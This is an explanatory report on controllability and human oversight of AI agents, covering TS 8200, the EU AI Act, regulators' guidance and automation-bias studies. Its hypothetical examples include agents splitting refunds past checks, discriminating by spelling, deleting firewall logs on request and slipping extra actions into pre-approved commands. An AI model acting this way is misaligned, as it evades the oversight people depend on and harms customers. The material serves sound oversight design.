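The simpler check failed because analysts reviewed every flagged customer but only 5% of those the system cleared, so they found all the false alarms and few of the missed cases. Flagging fewer people therefore looked like an improvement. A firm that monitored its refund agent only through customer complaints could make a similar mistake, since customers rarely complain about refunds that are too generous.

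The gate also blocked some good changes. When Akhtyamov left the old labels on the past cases, the gate rejected every proposal, so someone has to update the test whenever the rules change. In the hardest version of one task, it blocked the correct fix in half the runs. The simulation used no language models, and the right fix was always among the available options, so the results are evidence about the gate but not about whether real agents would propose good changes.

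The gate can't detect when a supplier updates the underlying model. Akhtyamov therefore recommends staying on one model version where possible and regularly running "canary probes", a fixed set of test prompts. If the answers suddenly differ, the model may have changed.

### Singapore's advice on small changes

IMDA warns that small modifications can have larger effects as a system of agents becomes more complex. It advises organisations to define in advance what will trigger a review, and suggests four kinds of trigger:

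- technical, such as a model update or a modified tool
- environmental, such as a change in the business or field of use
- performance, such as unusual behaviour or worse results
- regulatory, such as a new legal requirement

The depth of the review depends on the risk of the change. Minor changes, such as prompt refinements, may need only a light review. Material changes, such as a model update or more autonomy, may need a full review, and critical changes that affect high-stakes decisions may require an immediate new risk assessment.

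This saves effort, but the first category is questionable. Changing only the instructions affected prices in experiments by Fish's team and urgent bookings in experiments by Paliskara's team, so a prompt edit can matter more than a new model. A firm could instead run a short, fixed set of multi-agent tests after every edit and use the results to choose the level of review. Each edit would take longer and cost more, but the firm would no longer have to guess which changes are minor.

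IMDA also recommends introducing agents gradually. Singapore's Government Technology Agency did this with AI coding assistants. In October 2025, it first gave them only to its own employees, who could use them on lower-risk systems but could not connect them to outside tools through MCP, a common protocol. During this period, the agency built central monitoring and a way to connect approved tools. It then began to extend access to other agencies. It treated new users and new tools as separate increases in risk, even when the assistant stayed the same.

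### When another organisation makes the change

All these methods work less well when the change happens in someone else's system. In CERRE's hospital case, the surgical risk score feeds into software from other vendors. One product advises on anaesthetic doses, and another monitors patients on the ward, using tighter alarm settings for those at high risk.

Suppose the maker of the risk score updates it to be more accurate for elderly patients. The old version gave 1,000 patients aged over 80 a 12% risk of major complications, and the new version gives the correct figure, 8%. The ward software uses tight alarm settings only above 10%, so all 1,000 patients move to looser settings. About 80 of them will have major complications. If the tight settings catch 90% of these early and the looser ones catch 75%, the update reduces the number caught early from about 72 to 60.

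The update would pass the tests in a change control plan because the score has improved. CERRE considers a planned update like this one, judged by itself, probably not to be a substantial modification under EU law. The ward software's vendor has changed nothing, so it has no modification to assess. An impact assessment could cover other companies' products if the manufacturer knew which ones used the score, but a hospital might connect more products later.

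At least the hospital chose all the products and can see their combined results. The refund firm doesn't choose its customers' agents, so an update to those agents could raise the firm's risk without triggering a review.

#### Triggers based on monitored behaviour

A firm can respond to changes in results without knowing what caused them. Suppose the refund firm checks 200 randomly chosen complaints a week and normally finds that its agents mishandled two of them (1%). It starts a reassessment if it finds six or more. Chance alone would trigger a reassessment slightly less than once a year.

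If a change in customers' agents then doubles the failure rate to 2%, the firm has only about a 21% chance of noticing each week, so it takes nearly five weeks on average to detect the change. At 20,000 complaints a month, that delay means more than 200 extra failures. If the firm checked 1,000 complaints a week and set the trigger at 18 failures, it would have about a 70% chance of noticing each week, with a similar rate of false alarms, but would have to pay for five times as many checks. Monitoring therefore suits frequent, mild harms much better than rare, severe ones.

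Model suppliers serve many customers, so they may notice changes that individual firms can't. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office explained at a July 2026 meeting how providers of general-purpose models could analyse usage as part of their monitoring after release. This analysis might reveal a new pattern across thousands of agents, but only among agents that use the same supplier, and customers may object to it.

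#### Notice between organisations

Organisations could also help keep assessments valid by telling one another about changes. CERRE finds that the AI Act gives little guidance on how to do this. The Act doesn't appear to require a company that modifies someone else's system to inform the original provider, and a provider with many customers may be unable to monitor what they all do with its system.

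The hospital could solve much of this through its contracts. For example, it could require a month's notice of any update to the risk score and run the old and new versions side by side during that month. It would then see 1,000 elderly patients move below the 10% line before any alarm settings changed.

Notice works less well in larger groups. If ten organisations share a marketplace and each updates its agent twice a month, each will receive 18 notices a month, most of them irrelevant. The notices may have to be vague to protect trade secrets. They could also do harm among competitors, since firms that announce changes to their pricing agents in advance might find it easier to keep prices high. An organisation also can't notify people it doesn't know about, which rules out this approach for most of the refund firm's customers.

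#### Periodic retesting

Regular retests can find changes that nobody announced. If a firm retests every three months, it will find any change the test can detect within three months, and after about six weeks on average. Retests can also reveal gradual drift. If each monthly update lowers a hiring system's accuracy for one group by half a percentage point, no single update looks serious, but the loss after a year is six points. CERRE suggests that the AI Office could consider periodic checks on whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification.

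CERRE adds that regulators would have to weigh this against the burden on companies, and argues that routine updates should generally stay outside the rules on substantial modification. The paper series containing this analysis received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from lighter rules. But the burden is real, particularly for groups of agents. For example, running the scenarios from Paliskara's team monthly with Opus 5 agents would take about 41 billion tokens a year.

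A retest can also mislead if its simulated agents are out of date. If the refund firm tests against simulated customer agents it built in January, it may get the same reassuring result in June even if real customers now use better agents. It could update the simulations using recent complaints, but then it couldn't tell whether a worse result came from its own agents or from the harder test. To find out, it would have to run both the old and new tests each time, at roughly twice the cost.

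## What it means for a system to be controllable

An out-of-date assessment does less damage if someone can still correct the system when it misbehaves. Engineers, standards bodies and philosophers define this controllability differently, and a system can meet one definition but fail another.

### Control theory and the rank test

Control theory is the branch of engineering mathematics used to steer things such as aircraft and power grids. A system's state is a list of numbers that describes it at one moment, such as a rocket's height, speed and mass. The system is controllable if, for any starting state and any target state, some sequence of inputs takes it from the first to the second in finite time. Rudolf Kalman introduced the idea in 1959 and 1960, according to *Optimal trajectory tracking* (2016).

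Kalman also found a test for linear systems, in which doubling an input doubles its effect. If the state x has n numbers, a linear system moves from one step to the next by the rule:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

The matrix A describes how the current state carries over, and B describes how the inputs u enter. The system is controllable exactly when this matrix has rank n:

[B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B]

The rank is the number of independent columns, meaning columns that cannot be made by scaling and adding the others. Each column is a direction in which an input can push the state, immediately or some steps later. If there are fewer than n independent columns, some states cannot be reached with any inputs. The same test works for systems that change continuously.

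Suppose the refund firm has one support agent for France and another for Spain, and can only send both the same weekly instruction to be more or less generous. Let x₁ and x₂ be the number of euros by which the French and Spanish agents' average offers exceed their usual levels. An instruction of strength u adds u euros to both, and half of any earlier deviation remains a week later. In a second version of the example, only a quarter of the Spanish agent's deviation remains.

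| | B | AB, identical agents | AB, different agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| French agent | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Spanish agent | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

For identical agents, the AB column is half the B column, so the rank is 1. The firm can raise or lower both offers together but can't change the difference between them, because the instruction cancels out of x₁ − x₂, which halves every week.

When the agents differ, the columns are independent and the rank is 2. To get French offers 10 euros above their usual level and Spanish offers at theirs, the firm sends an instruction of +40 and then one of −10. After the first week, both are 40 euros up. After the second, France is at 0.5 × 40 − 10 = 10 and Spain is at 0.25 × 40 − 10 = 0. *Linear Systems, 2019*, a course at LTH, Lund University, has a similar example with tanks and gives the general rule. If the parts of a linear system don't affect one another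 and share a single input, the system is controllable exactly when the input reaches every part and no two parts respond at the same rate.

Losing control over the difference between the two identical agents may not matter if the difference shrinks on its own. If they start 20 euros apart, the gap shrinks to about 1 euro after four weeks. But if deviations grew by 20% a week, perhaps because each agent learned from its own past offers, the gap would be about 124 euros after ten weeks, and no shared instruction could close it. Friedland makes the same distinction in the textbook *Control System Design*, where an uncontrollable part is harmless if it dies away and potentially disastrous if it is unstable.

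### How much the test can show

*Optimal Sensor and Actuator Placement in Complex Dynamical Networks* (2013) points out that Kalman's test gives only a yes or a no. Suppose the Spanish agent keeps 49% of a deviation and the French agent 50%. The rank is still 2, but the firm would have to send +1,000 and then −490 to get the same result as before. For a week, both agents would offer customers 1,000 euros too much. The definition of controllability allows this because it covers only where the system starts and ends.

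The rank test also assumes that inputs can be as large as necessary. *Control in finite and infinite dimension* (2023) explains that the test's guarantees no longer hold once inputs are limited. If the firm capped its instruction at 50 euros in either direction, two agents that started at their usual levels could never get more than about 2 euros apart. They would still pass the test, but in practice the firm would have almost no separate control over them.

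The test is hard to carry out on large networks. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015), a review by Liu and Barabási, explains that small rounding errors can spoil the calculation and that the strengths of the links are often unknown. An alternative is to look only at a map of who influences whom. A linear network fails the test if some member can't be reached from any input. It also fails if a group of members takes all its signals from a smaller group, as when two followers simply copy one leader. A follower's own memory counts as a source of signals, which is why it can help to have agents that respond differently. A firm could draw such a map of its own agents, but not of an open environment where other people's agents come and go.

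Agents built on language models are far from linear. Their state includes everything in their context and stored notes, which nobody can reduce to a few meaningful numbers. Stating an instruction twice as firmly doesn't double its effect, and the result can vary by chance even when everything else stays the same. *A Unified Kalman-Type Classification of Controllability for Linear Stochastic Systems* (2026) extends rank tests to systems with random noise, but only linear ones. An agent that learns also changes its own equivalents of A and B.

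Engineers often treat a nonlinear system as linear near a point of balance. For a stick balanced on someone's palm, they usually replace the sine of the stick's angle from vertical with the angle itself. The error is about 0.1% at 5 degrees and 21% at 60 degrees, so the approximation works until the stick has tilted far from vertical. Nobody has exact equations for a language-model agent that could be approximated this way.

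The linear model can also be too pessimistic. In the capacity experiment described earlier, nine identical agents all sent their jobs to service A. A shared instruction to "choose B with a chance of one in five" would have split the group about 87% of the time, if the agents had followed it properly, because each would have made its own random choice. The rank test therefore can't establish whether a real group of agents is controllable. It suggests checking whether an instruction can reach every agent and whether the firm can separately instruct agents it might need to treat differently.

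### ISO/IEC TS 8200

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), better known as TS 8200, offers a more practical framework. It is a voluntary technical specification, intended mainly as guidance for design and use. It describes controllability as a technical prerequisite of human oversight, which Article 14 of the AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

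Under TS 8200, an AI system is controllable if a controller can intervene in its functioning. The controller is an authorised human or "another external agent", so it could be a separate piece of software. The system has to represent its state to the controller well enough to be controlled, and it has to accept and carry out instructions that change that state. Control theory treats the first requirement as a separate property, observability. However, TS 8200 requires only that the controller can reach a limited set of target states that stakeholders find acceptable, whereas control theory requires that it can reach every possible state.

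#### States and transitions

Suppose the refund firm wants to be able to switch its support agent from making offers automatically to drafting them for an employee to approve. ISO/IEC recommends that each state mean something to the business, last long enough to test, be visible to qualified people and be reachable through defined operations. The controller can observe a state by requesting values, receiving signals or watching what the system physically does.

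A safe state involves no unwanted consequences or loss of control and doesn't lead to either. All other states are unsafe, including uncertain ones, so if the firm can't tell which mode its agent is in, it should treat the state as unsafe. The most serious case is an "out of control state", in which the system can't receive or execute feasible instructions, for example because a connection has failed.

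This scheme separates safety from success. In ISO/IEC's example, an AI system wrongly predicts that a loan applicant won't repay, and so blocks the loan. The system has failed to operate as specified, but has not necessarily entered an unsafe state. That distinction is reasonable for an engineer who wants to know whether the software is still under control. But in an ethical risk assessment, the wrongful refusal is itself a hazard, and the applicant might well call it an unwanted consequence.

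An instruction from the controller, an automatic rule or an outside event can trigger a transition. In the refund example, an employee gives the instruction, and the software withdraws the agent's permission to make offers and sends its drafts to a queue. The system and its surroundings may then adapt to each other for a time. For example, the queue might grow so long that customers complain a second time, which gives the agent more to draft.

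If a transition fails, the system can return to its original state and try again. This would be the wrong fallback for the refund firm, because the firm is trying to leave that state. Stopping all offers would be safer. Even a successful transition may have irreversible side effects.

#### Transferring control

TS 8200 calls the places where a controller can act on a system "control points", which might be software functions or physical switches. In a transfer of control, one controller releases a set of these points and another takes them over, possibly with a confirmation. At that stage, the new controller has not yet changed anything. For example, an employee who has taken over the support agent's permissions still has to decide what to do about the offers in progress.

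During the handover, the employee may not know which customers have already accepted an offer, and the software may continue to process an earlier command. ISO/IEC therefore advises designers to plan the handover carefully. The refund firm could have the agent send the employee a list of pending offers and freeze those offers until the employee confirms receipt.

Controlling a system takes time, energy and materials, and it also affects the outside world. If staff take over from the system and 300 customers each wait an extra 20 minutes as a result, those customers lose 100 hours in total. An assessor should count those hours, especially if the firm is deciding how readily its staff should intervene.

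#### Verification, learning and groups of systems

TS 8200 covers testing whether control is effective, including functional and non-functional tests, validation (including retrospective validation) and example documentation for the results. The refund firm might practise 100 takeovers, check that each one stops new offers, and record how long that takes. Even if all 100 worked, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3%, by the same calculation as for the test complaints.

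Systems that keep learning have their own clause of requirements. They need one because the framework relies on designers identifying a system's states in advance. ISO/IEC acknowledges that nobody can fully determine a deep learning model's possible outputs, so unidentified states can always exist. If a support agent learned to split large refunds into small ones, it would be in a state missing from the firm's list. Employees could still withdraw the agent's permission to pay, because that control doesn't depend on knowing what the agent has learned. But they would first have to notice a problem, and a display designed around the old states might not show one.

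The framework fits groups of agents less well. TS 8200 uses the phrase "system of systems" for an AI system combined with the system that controls it, rather than for a group of agents. It allows an AI system to have several components, each with its own control points, so the firm could treat both refund agents as one system and pause them together. However, it has no clause devoted to interactions between separate AI systems. When agents have different owners, there may be no controller with access to all the control points, which is one reason financial markets have rules for halting all trading.

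### Intervening in time

A control can work as designed and still be too slow to prevent harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that the support agent emails a customer's bank details to the wrong person. The email leaves the firm's server after 2 seconds, and the leak is then irreversible. The monitoring software takes 5 seconds to detect the mistake, and an employee needs another 20 seconds to open the case, understand it and take over.

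The employee can press the stop button after 25 seconds, which is 23 seconds too late. Speeding up only the detection or only the handover wouldn't help, because each takes longer than 2 seconds. A person can prevent this leak only if the agent needs their approval before it sends the email.

The stop button would still limit a repeated mistake. If the agent sent a wrong email every 10 seconds, three would go out before the employee stopped it. But if the emails leaked bank details, the first one may be enough to cause the harm.

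Approval takes time. If the agent sends 1,000 emails a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, checking them all takes more than eight hours, and a tired reader is likely to approve almost everything. If only 5% of the emails contain financial details and the firm checks just those, the work takes 25 minutes a day.

The firm could also extend the deadline. If it held all outgoing emails for 30 seconds, the leak would become irreversible after 32 seconds, leaving the employee 7 seconds to spare. Or it could use a software filter as the controller. The filter might block an email in a fraction of a second, but only if it recognised the bank details.

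The road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262 defines controllability as the ability to avoid harm "through the timely reactions of the driver". Engineers rate each hazard from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable). In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for the truck maker Daimler's subsidiary Torc Robotics, point out that this definition assumes an attentive driver, so it can't apply directly to highly automated vehicles. They propose considering instead how well the vehicle can fall back on its own systems and how predictable it is to people outside. Predictability is useful for other agents too, since a pedestrian who can foresee what a truck will do can step out of its way.

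### Meaningful human control

A person may be able to stop a system in time but lack good grounds for deciding whether to. The phrase "meaningful human control" became prominent in debates about autonomous weapons, where critics feared that a soldier might approve targets without understanding why the machine had chosen them. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it in detail in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), adapting a theory by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza in which people control their actions if those actions come from a decision-making process that is their own and responds to reasons.

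Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its situation. The tracing condition requires that the system's actions can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to see why others could hold them responsible for those effects.

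Suppose the refund firm's support agent has learned that customers who make many spelling mistakes rarely appeal. It offers these customers less because its target is to close complaints cheaply. The firm holds every offer for an hour before sending it. A contractor's employee watches a live log and can stop any offer within a second, and the firm has tested this control hundreds of times. The agent reports its state and obeys instructions, so it meets both of TS 8200's conditions, and the employee has plenty of time to intervene.

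The agent nevertheless fails the tracking condition, because its offers depend partly on how well people spell, while the relevant reason for a refund is whether the claim is valid. It also fails the tracing condition, because nobody understands how it sets its offers. The contractor's employee can see the offers but was never told how the agent calculates them, and the manager who set the target doesn't know what the agent has learned and can't find out. Retraining the agent on the validity of claims would fix only the tracking, and training the employee would fix only the tracing.

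A car airbag is almost the reverse case. It inflates in a few hundredths of a second, so no one can intervene once a crash has begun. But it responds to the relevant fact, a severe impact, and its engineers understand what it does and the injuries it can cause. It can therefore be under meaningful human control even though nobody controls it as it inflates. This makes the theory useful for fast systems like the one in the email example, where any human judgement has to come before the action.

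*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) lists three requirements for remote control: a qualified human operator, a two-way communication link and monitoring information. An inspector could check the link and the information quite easily, and the contractor's employee has both. It is harder to determine whether the employee is qualified, and that requirement is the closest of the three to the tracing condition.

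The theory sets no threshold for how much a person must understand, and "in a position to understand" could cover a manager who had access to the technical documents but never read them. People may also disagree about which reasons are relevant. For instance, the firm's legitimate reason to prevent fraud may conflict with a customer's reason to want quick payment.

When agents interact, both conditions need to apply to the group as well as to each agent. In the washing machine case, each refund agent responded to a legitimate reason and may have had a manager who understood it. But the pair's behaviour served neither reason, and perhaps no one at the firm understood the two agents together. It is hard to say who could meet the tracing condition for a group of rival firms' pricing agents.

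An assessor can test for some of these failures. To test tracking, the firm could write 200 pairs of complaints that differ only in spelling. If the agent offered less for the poorly spelled version in 60 pairs and more in only 10, spelling would almost certainly be affecting its decisions. To test tracing, the assessor could ask the responsible manager to predict what the agents would do with 20 new complaints, including some that involve both agents, and explain why. A manager who did little better than guessing would not understand the system well enough. Even a manager who did well would need to retake the test after the agents changed.

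## What regulators require of human oversight

From 2 December 2027, the AI Act will require companies to ensure people can understand, override and stop the high-risk AI systems listed in Annex III. Article 14 covers how providers design these systems, and Article 26 covers how deployers use them. Regulators elsewhere have published mostly voluntary advice specifically on AI agents. Nearly all of these rules depend on people noticing when a system goes wrong, but experiments suggest that people often fail to notice.

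### The five abilities in Article 14

Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. They can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026, lists five things that overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". These overseers might be recruiters at the retailer in CERRE's example, which uses AI to rank applicants for shop jobs.

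The recruiters must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results. For instance, they should know whether it tends to misjudge people who have changed careers. A provider can explain the weaknesses it found in testing, but not those that appear later, when the system or the applicants change.

Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which is a weaker requirement than resisting it. Recruiters could know about the bias and still follow the ranking. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A recruiter with 300 applications to check before lunch has little choice but to trust the system, and the retailer sets that workload. The requirement is also hard to enforce, because an inspector can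 more easily check whether staff received a warning than whether they still think about it.

The third ability is to interpret the output correctly. If the system gives an applicant a score of 80, the recruiters need to know whether this means the applicant has an 80% chance of doing well in the job or only ranked above 80% of the others. An applicant could rank high in a weak field and still be unsuitable.

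Recruiters must be free to disregard, override or reverse the output "in any particular situation", but their ability to do so depends on what they can see. If 1,000 people apply and the system displays only the top 50, recruiters can reject any of the 50 but can't reinstate a good applicant ranked 51st. Showing them a random sample of the other 950 as well would let them reverse some of the system's rejections.

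Finally, they must be able to intervene, or to halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. Suppose they stop it after it has scored 400 of the 1,000 applicants. If the scheduling software then invites the best of those 400 to interview, the other 600 lose their chance. In a safe state, the software would hold all the invitations until someone had considered every applicant.

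Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, although the word "effectively" might give an authority grounds to object if they caught almost none. It also generally doesn't specify when they must act, except in remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a list of names. A deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Separate confirmation matters because, as with AI checkers, a second person who copies the first catches nothing new. EU or national law can waive this rule for police, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the rule disproportionate.

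The article refers to "the high-risk AI system", which makes it less clear what overseers must be able to do when several systems interact. Suppose the ranking system favours applicants who can start soon, and another company's scheduling agent offers the earliest interviews to those at the top of the ranking. Applicants lower down then appear less available, so the ranking system marks them down further. Someone who oversees only the ranking may see nothing wrong. The duty would cover this feedback loop if one provider supplied both as a single system, but if two providers supplied them separately, it is unclear whether either would have to make the loop visible.

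### The deployer's duties and the unfinished standards

The provider makes human oversight possible, and the deployer must assign people to do it. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support. A junior recruiter who needs a director's permission to override the system's ranking of candidates would probably lack that authority. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and, in most cases, keep the logs they control for at least six months.

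If a deployer has reason to think the system may pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, the deployer must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Because these duties cover a whole deployment, while an override affects only one decision, they could help with harms that only show up across many decisions, such as a ranking that gradually places older applicants lower, provided someone at the retailer checks the overall results.

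European standards should eventually show providers how to meet Article 14. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. Nannini and colleagues found that the January 2026 drafts left out agents that delegate to other agents. ISO/IEC TS 8200 gives engineering detail on transfers of control, but following it does not create a legal presumption of compliance. Until the European standards are ready, providers can use the guideline on Article 14 from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency.

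### Singapore's advice on approvals

IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of all agent actions is impractical at scale. It advises organisations to choose checkpoints where an agent must wait for a person's approval. These should cover high-stakes actions, such as final decisions in healthcare, and irreversible ones, such as payments. Unusual behaviour can also trigger a checkpoint, such as when an agent picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users may add their own checkpoints, such as for purchases above a certain price.

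The form of an approval request also affects whether the reviewer reads it properly. IMDA recommends a short explanation of the action and its risk instead of pages of logs. The reviewer can approve or reject a simple action, but it may be better to let them edit a complicated plan, and they might have to write down their reasons before deciding on a high-risk action. If nobody is available to approve an action, the agent should not take it.

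CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, is one of IMDA's case studies. It can read files without asking but needs approval to change them, and that approval lasts for one session. When it wants to run a complicated command, it explains in plain language what the command would do, including side effects. Programmers can permanently approve a type of command, which spares them repeated requests but makes misuse possible. For example, a programmer might approve a command that downloads documentation, and the agent might later use a similar command that also writes an unexpected file. Tencent's software therefore checks approved commands for suspicious additions and can ask for approval again.

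For higher-risk actions, IMDA prefers controls in the surrounding system to instructions in a prompt, as it does in its OpenClaw advice. For example, an organisation can block a tool instead of telling an agent not to use it, or build a required order of steps into the software. IMDA acknowledges that some risks are hard to define by fixed rules. Offensive language, for instance, takes too many forms for a list of banned words, so another model may be better at detecting it.

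Organisations should also monitor the people who give approvals. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change what an agent proposes (the override rate) and how quickly they respond. A very low override rate may mean reviewers approve everything, and very fast responses may mean they don't read the requests. For example, most people need about 50 seconds to read 200 words, so someone who approves 200-word emails after four seconds can't have read them. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ greatly from everyone else's.

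Response times are easier to interpret than override rates. If a reviewer rejects 5 of 1,000 refund offers, they may have caught every wrong offer or missed 45 out of 50. The firm would need another way to find out how many were wrong.

### Guidance from six cyber agencies

On 1 May 2026, six national cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). Its first recommendation is more cautious than Singapore's. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to prevent an agent approved for such tasks from moving on to riskier ones by itself.

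System designers or operators, rather than the agent itself, should decide when an agent needs approval. This addresses a weakness of Dayos's scheme for IT requests, in which the agent categorizes each request. The agencies want people to be able to watch and interrupt a task, approve important decisions, and audit and reverse the results. An agent that is unsure should stop and refer the matter to a person.

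One of the agencies' examples shows why a person's request shouldn't count as approval. An organisation gives an agent permission to change files on all its computers so that it can install security updates. A malicious employee asks it to install an update and, "while you are at it", to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, and evidence of an intrusion may disappear. The agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a human has reviewed it, and keeping agents in environments where they can't alter logs at all.

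They also warn that checking an agent's permissions only at startup lets an attacker exploit an approval that is no longer valid. In another example, an attacker takes over a scheduling tool connected to a customer support agent that still relies on old permissions, then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. A reviewer who looked only at individual refunds would probably have been too late, and separating the agents would have helped more.

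The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that several agents and a person approve actions with high stakes. Approval by several agents adds little if they share a model and its blind spots. Like IMDA, the agencies acknowledge that agents can act faster than people can monitor them. They also recommend analysing the system as a whole and regularly testing whether agents can get around human approval.

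### The FCA's expectations for financial firms

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) set out its expectations on 24 November 2026 in *Our approach to Agentic AI*. A regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for meeting their obligations even if another company supplied the AI. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks they create, and which controls they need "in real time and in stress situations". Controls therefore also have to work when activity is unusually high. If a bank's staff can review 50 unusual payments an hour, for instance, the bank needs a plan for an hour in which its agents produce 5,000.

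The FCA also considers agents that act for customers. Firms should work out how to recognise these agents, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. They should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs, and what liability this might create for them. For example, a customer's agent might cancel a home insurance policy and buy a cheaper one that excludes floods. Both insurers may have full control over their own systems, but neither would know whether the customer agreed to give up the flood cover.

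Customers can either approve each transaction or let the agent act within limits set in advance, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). The FCA has also stressed the need for clear limits in its examples of good and poor practice, as O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*. In the insurance example, a rule against reducing the cover might have protected the customer, but a price limit would not have.

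The expectations mainly explain how existing rules apply. Regulated firms must follow those rules, including the Consumer Duty, which requires them to avoid causing customers foreseeable harm. The FCA can also act against technology companies whose agents provide regulated services without authorisation. It plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms and policymakers, so its position may become more detailed.

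### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Human control has been a central issue in international talks on autonomous weapons for more than a decade. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that a UN conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing countries to binding rules. Nearly 100 countries had supported negotiations on a legally binding ban, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). The talks take place under a weapons convention whose 128 members decide by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for the weak result.

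The expert group that prepared for the conference had already agreed in 2023 that states should limit the types of targets these weapons can engage, and how long, where and on what scale they operate. Later working drafts added a call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and would prohibit weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and control as the laws of war require.

These drafts would require predictable effects. A commander can sometimes ensure these without predicting each drone's route, for example by confining a swarm to one valley for an hour. Confinement would not be enough if a school bus drove into the valley during that hour. The phrase "context-appropriate" does not specify whether a person must then be able to call off the attack, and states disagree about how much control is necessary. The drafts are not law, and the 2028 text could differ from them.

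### How the requirements compare

| | Who must be able to intervene | When | One agent or the whole system | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | People the deployer assigns, with competence, training and authority | During use; before acting on a biometric match | The high-risk system, which may contain several agents | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| IMDA | Trained reviewers who know the field; users can add checks | Before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and when behaviour is unusual | Mainly single actions, backed by automatic monitoring | No |
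| Six cyber agencies | Human reviewers, at points that designers or operators choose | Before high-impact actions, during tasks and afterwards | Both | No |
| FCA | The firm, under accountable senior managers; customers can approve payments or set limits | In real time and under stress | The firm's systems and its dealings with customers' agents | The rules behind it do |
| UN drafts on weapons | Not settled | Not settled; includes limits set before use | The weapon and the operation | Not at present |

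None of these sources gives anyone the power to stop a group of agents that belong to different organisations. An exchange has a similar power, since it can halt trading.

### Whether overseers catch errors

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment on automation bias in 1999. Students performed a simulated flight task that included watching gauges. Some had a computer that alerted them to problems and was usually right. When it failed to give an alert, these students missed 41% of the problems, while students without a computer missed 3%. Both groups could see the problems clearly on the gauges, so the first group had probably stopped checking them carefully.

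Wrong AI suggestions can mislead experts too. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did considerably better with wrong suggestions, but they still rated only 46% of those images correctly, compared with 82% when the suggestion was correct.

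Errors are probably rare in any product that stays in use for long, and people may find rare errors harder to catch than common ones. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images, similar to airport X-rays, for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If the same is true of people approving an agent's proposals, they will get worse at catching its mistakes as it becomes more reliable. Fewer harmful mistakes might still get past them overall. If the agent went from making 500 bad proposals in 1,000 to making 10, and its overseers' miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, the number that got through would fall from 35 to 3.

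Frequent requests may also lead people to review each one less carefully. In an observational study of 112 primary care clinicians, Jessica Ancker and colleagues found in 2017 that clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder from their medical software with each additional one they received per visit. However, patients who trigger many reminders may differ from other patients. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of its permission requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests may have been fine.

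Another Anthropic study, from February 2026, suggests that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code work without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may have switched from approving each step to watching for problems. The study measured how often users intervened but not how many errors they missed, so it can't show which approach is safer.

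Some overseers do catch errors in real work. In a 2020 paper, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child welfare hotline in the United States where a technical fault had caused the software to show staff some incorrect risk scores. They found that staff were less likely to follow the incorrect scores than the correct ones. The staff had spoken to the callers and could look up family records, so they didn't depend on the score alone. The refund firm could apply this by giving its reviewers the customer's original complaint as well as the agent's summary.

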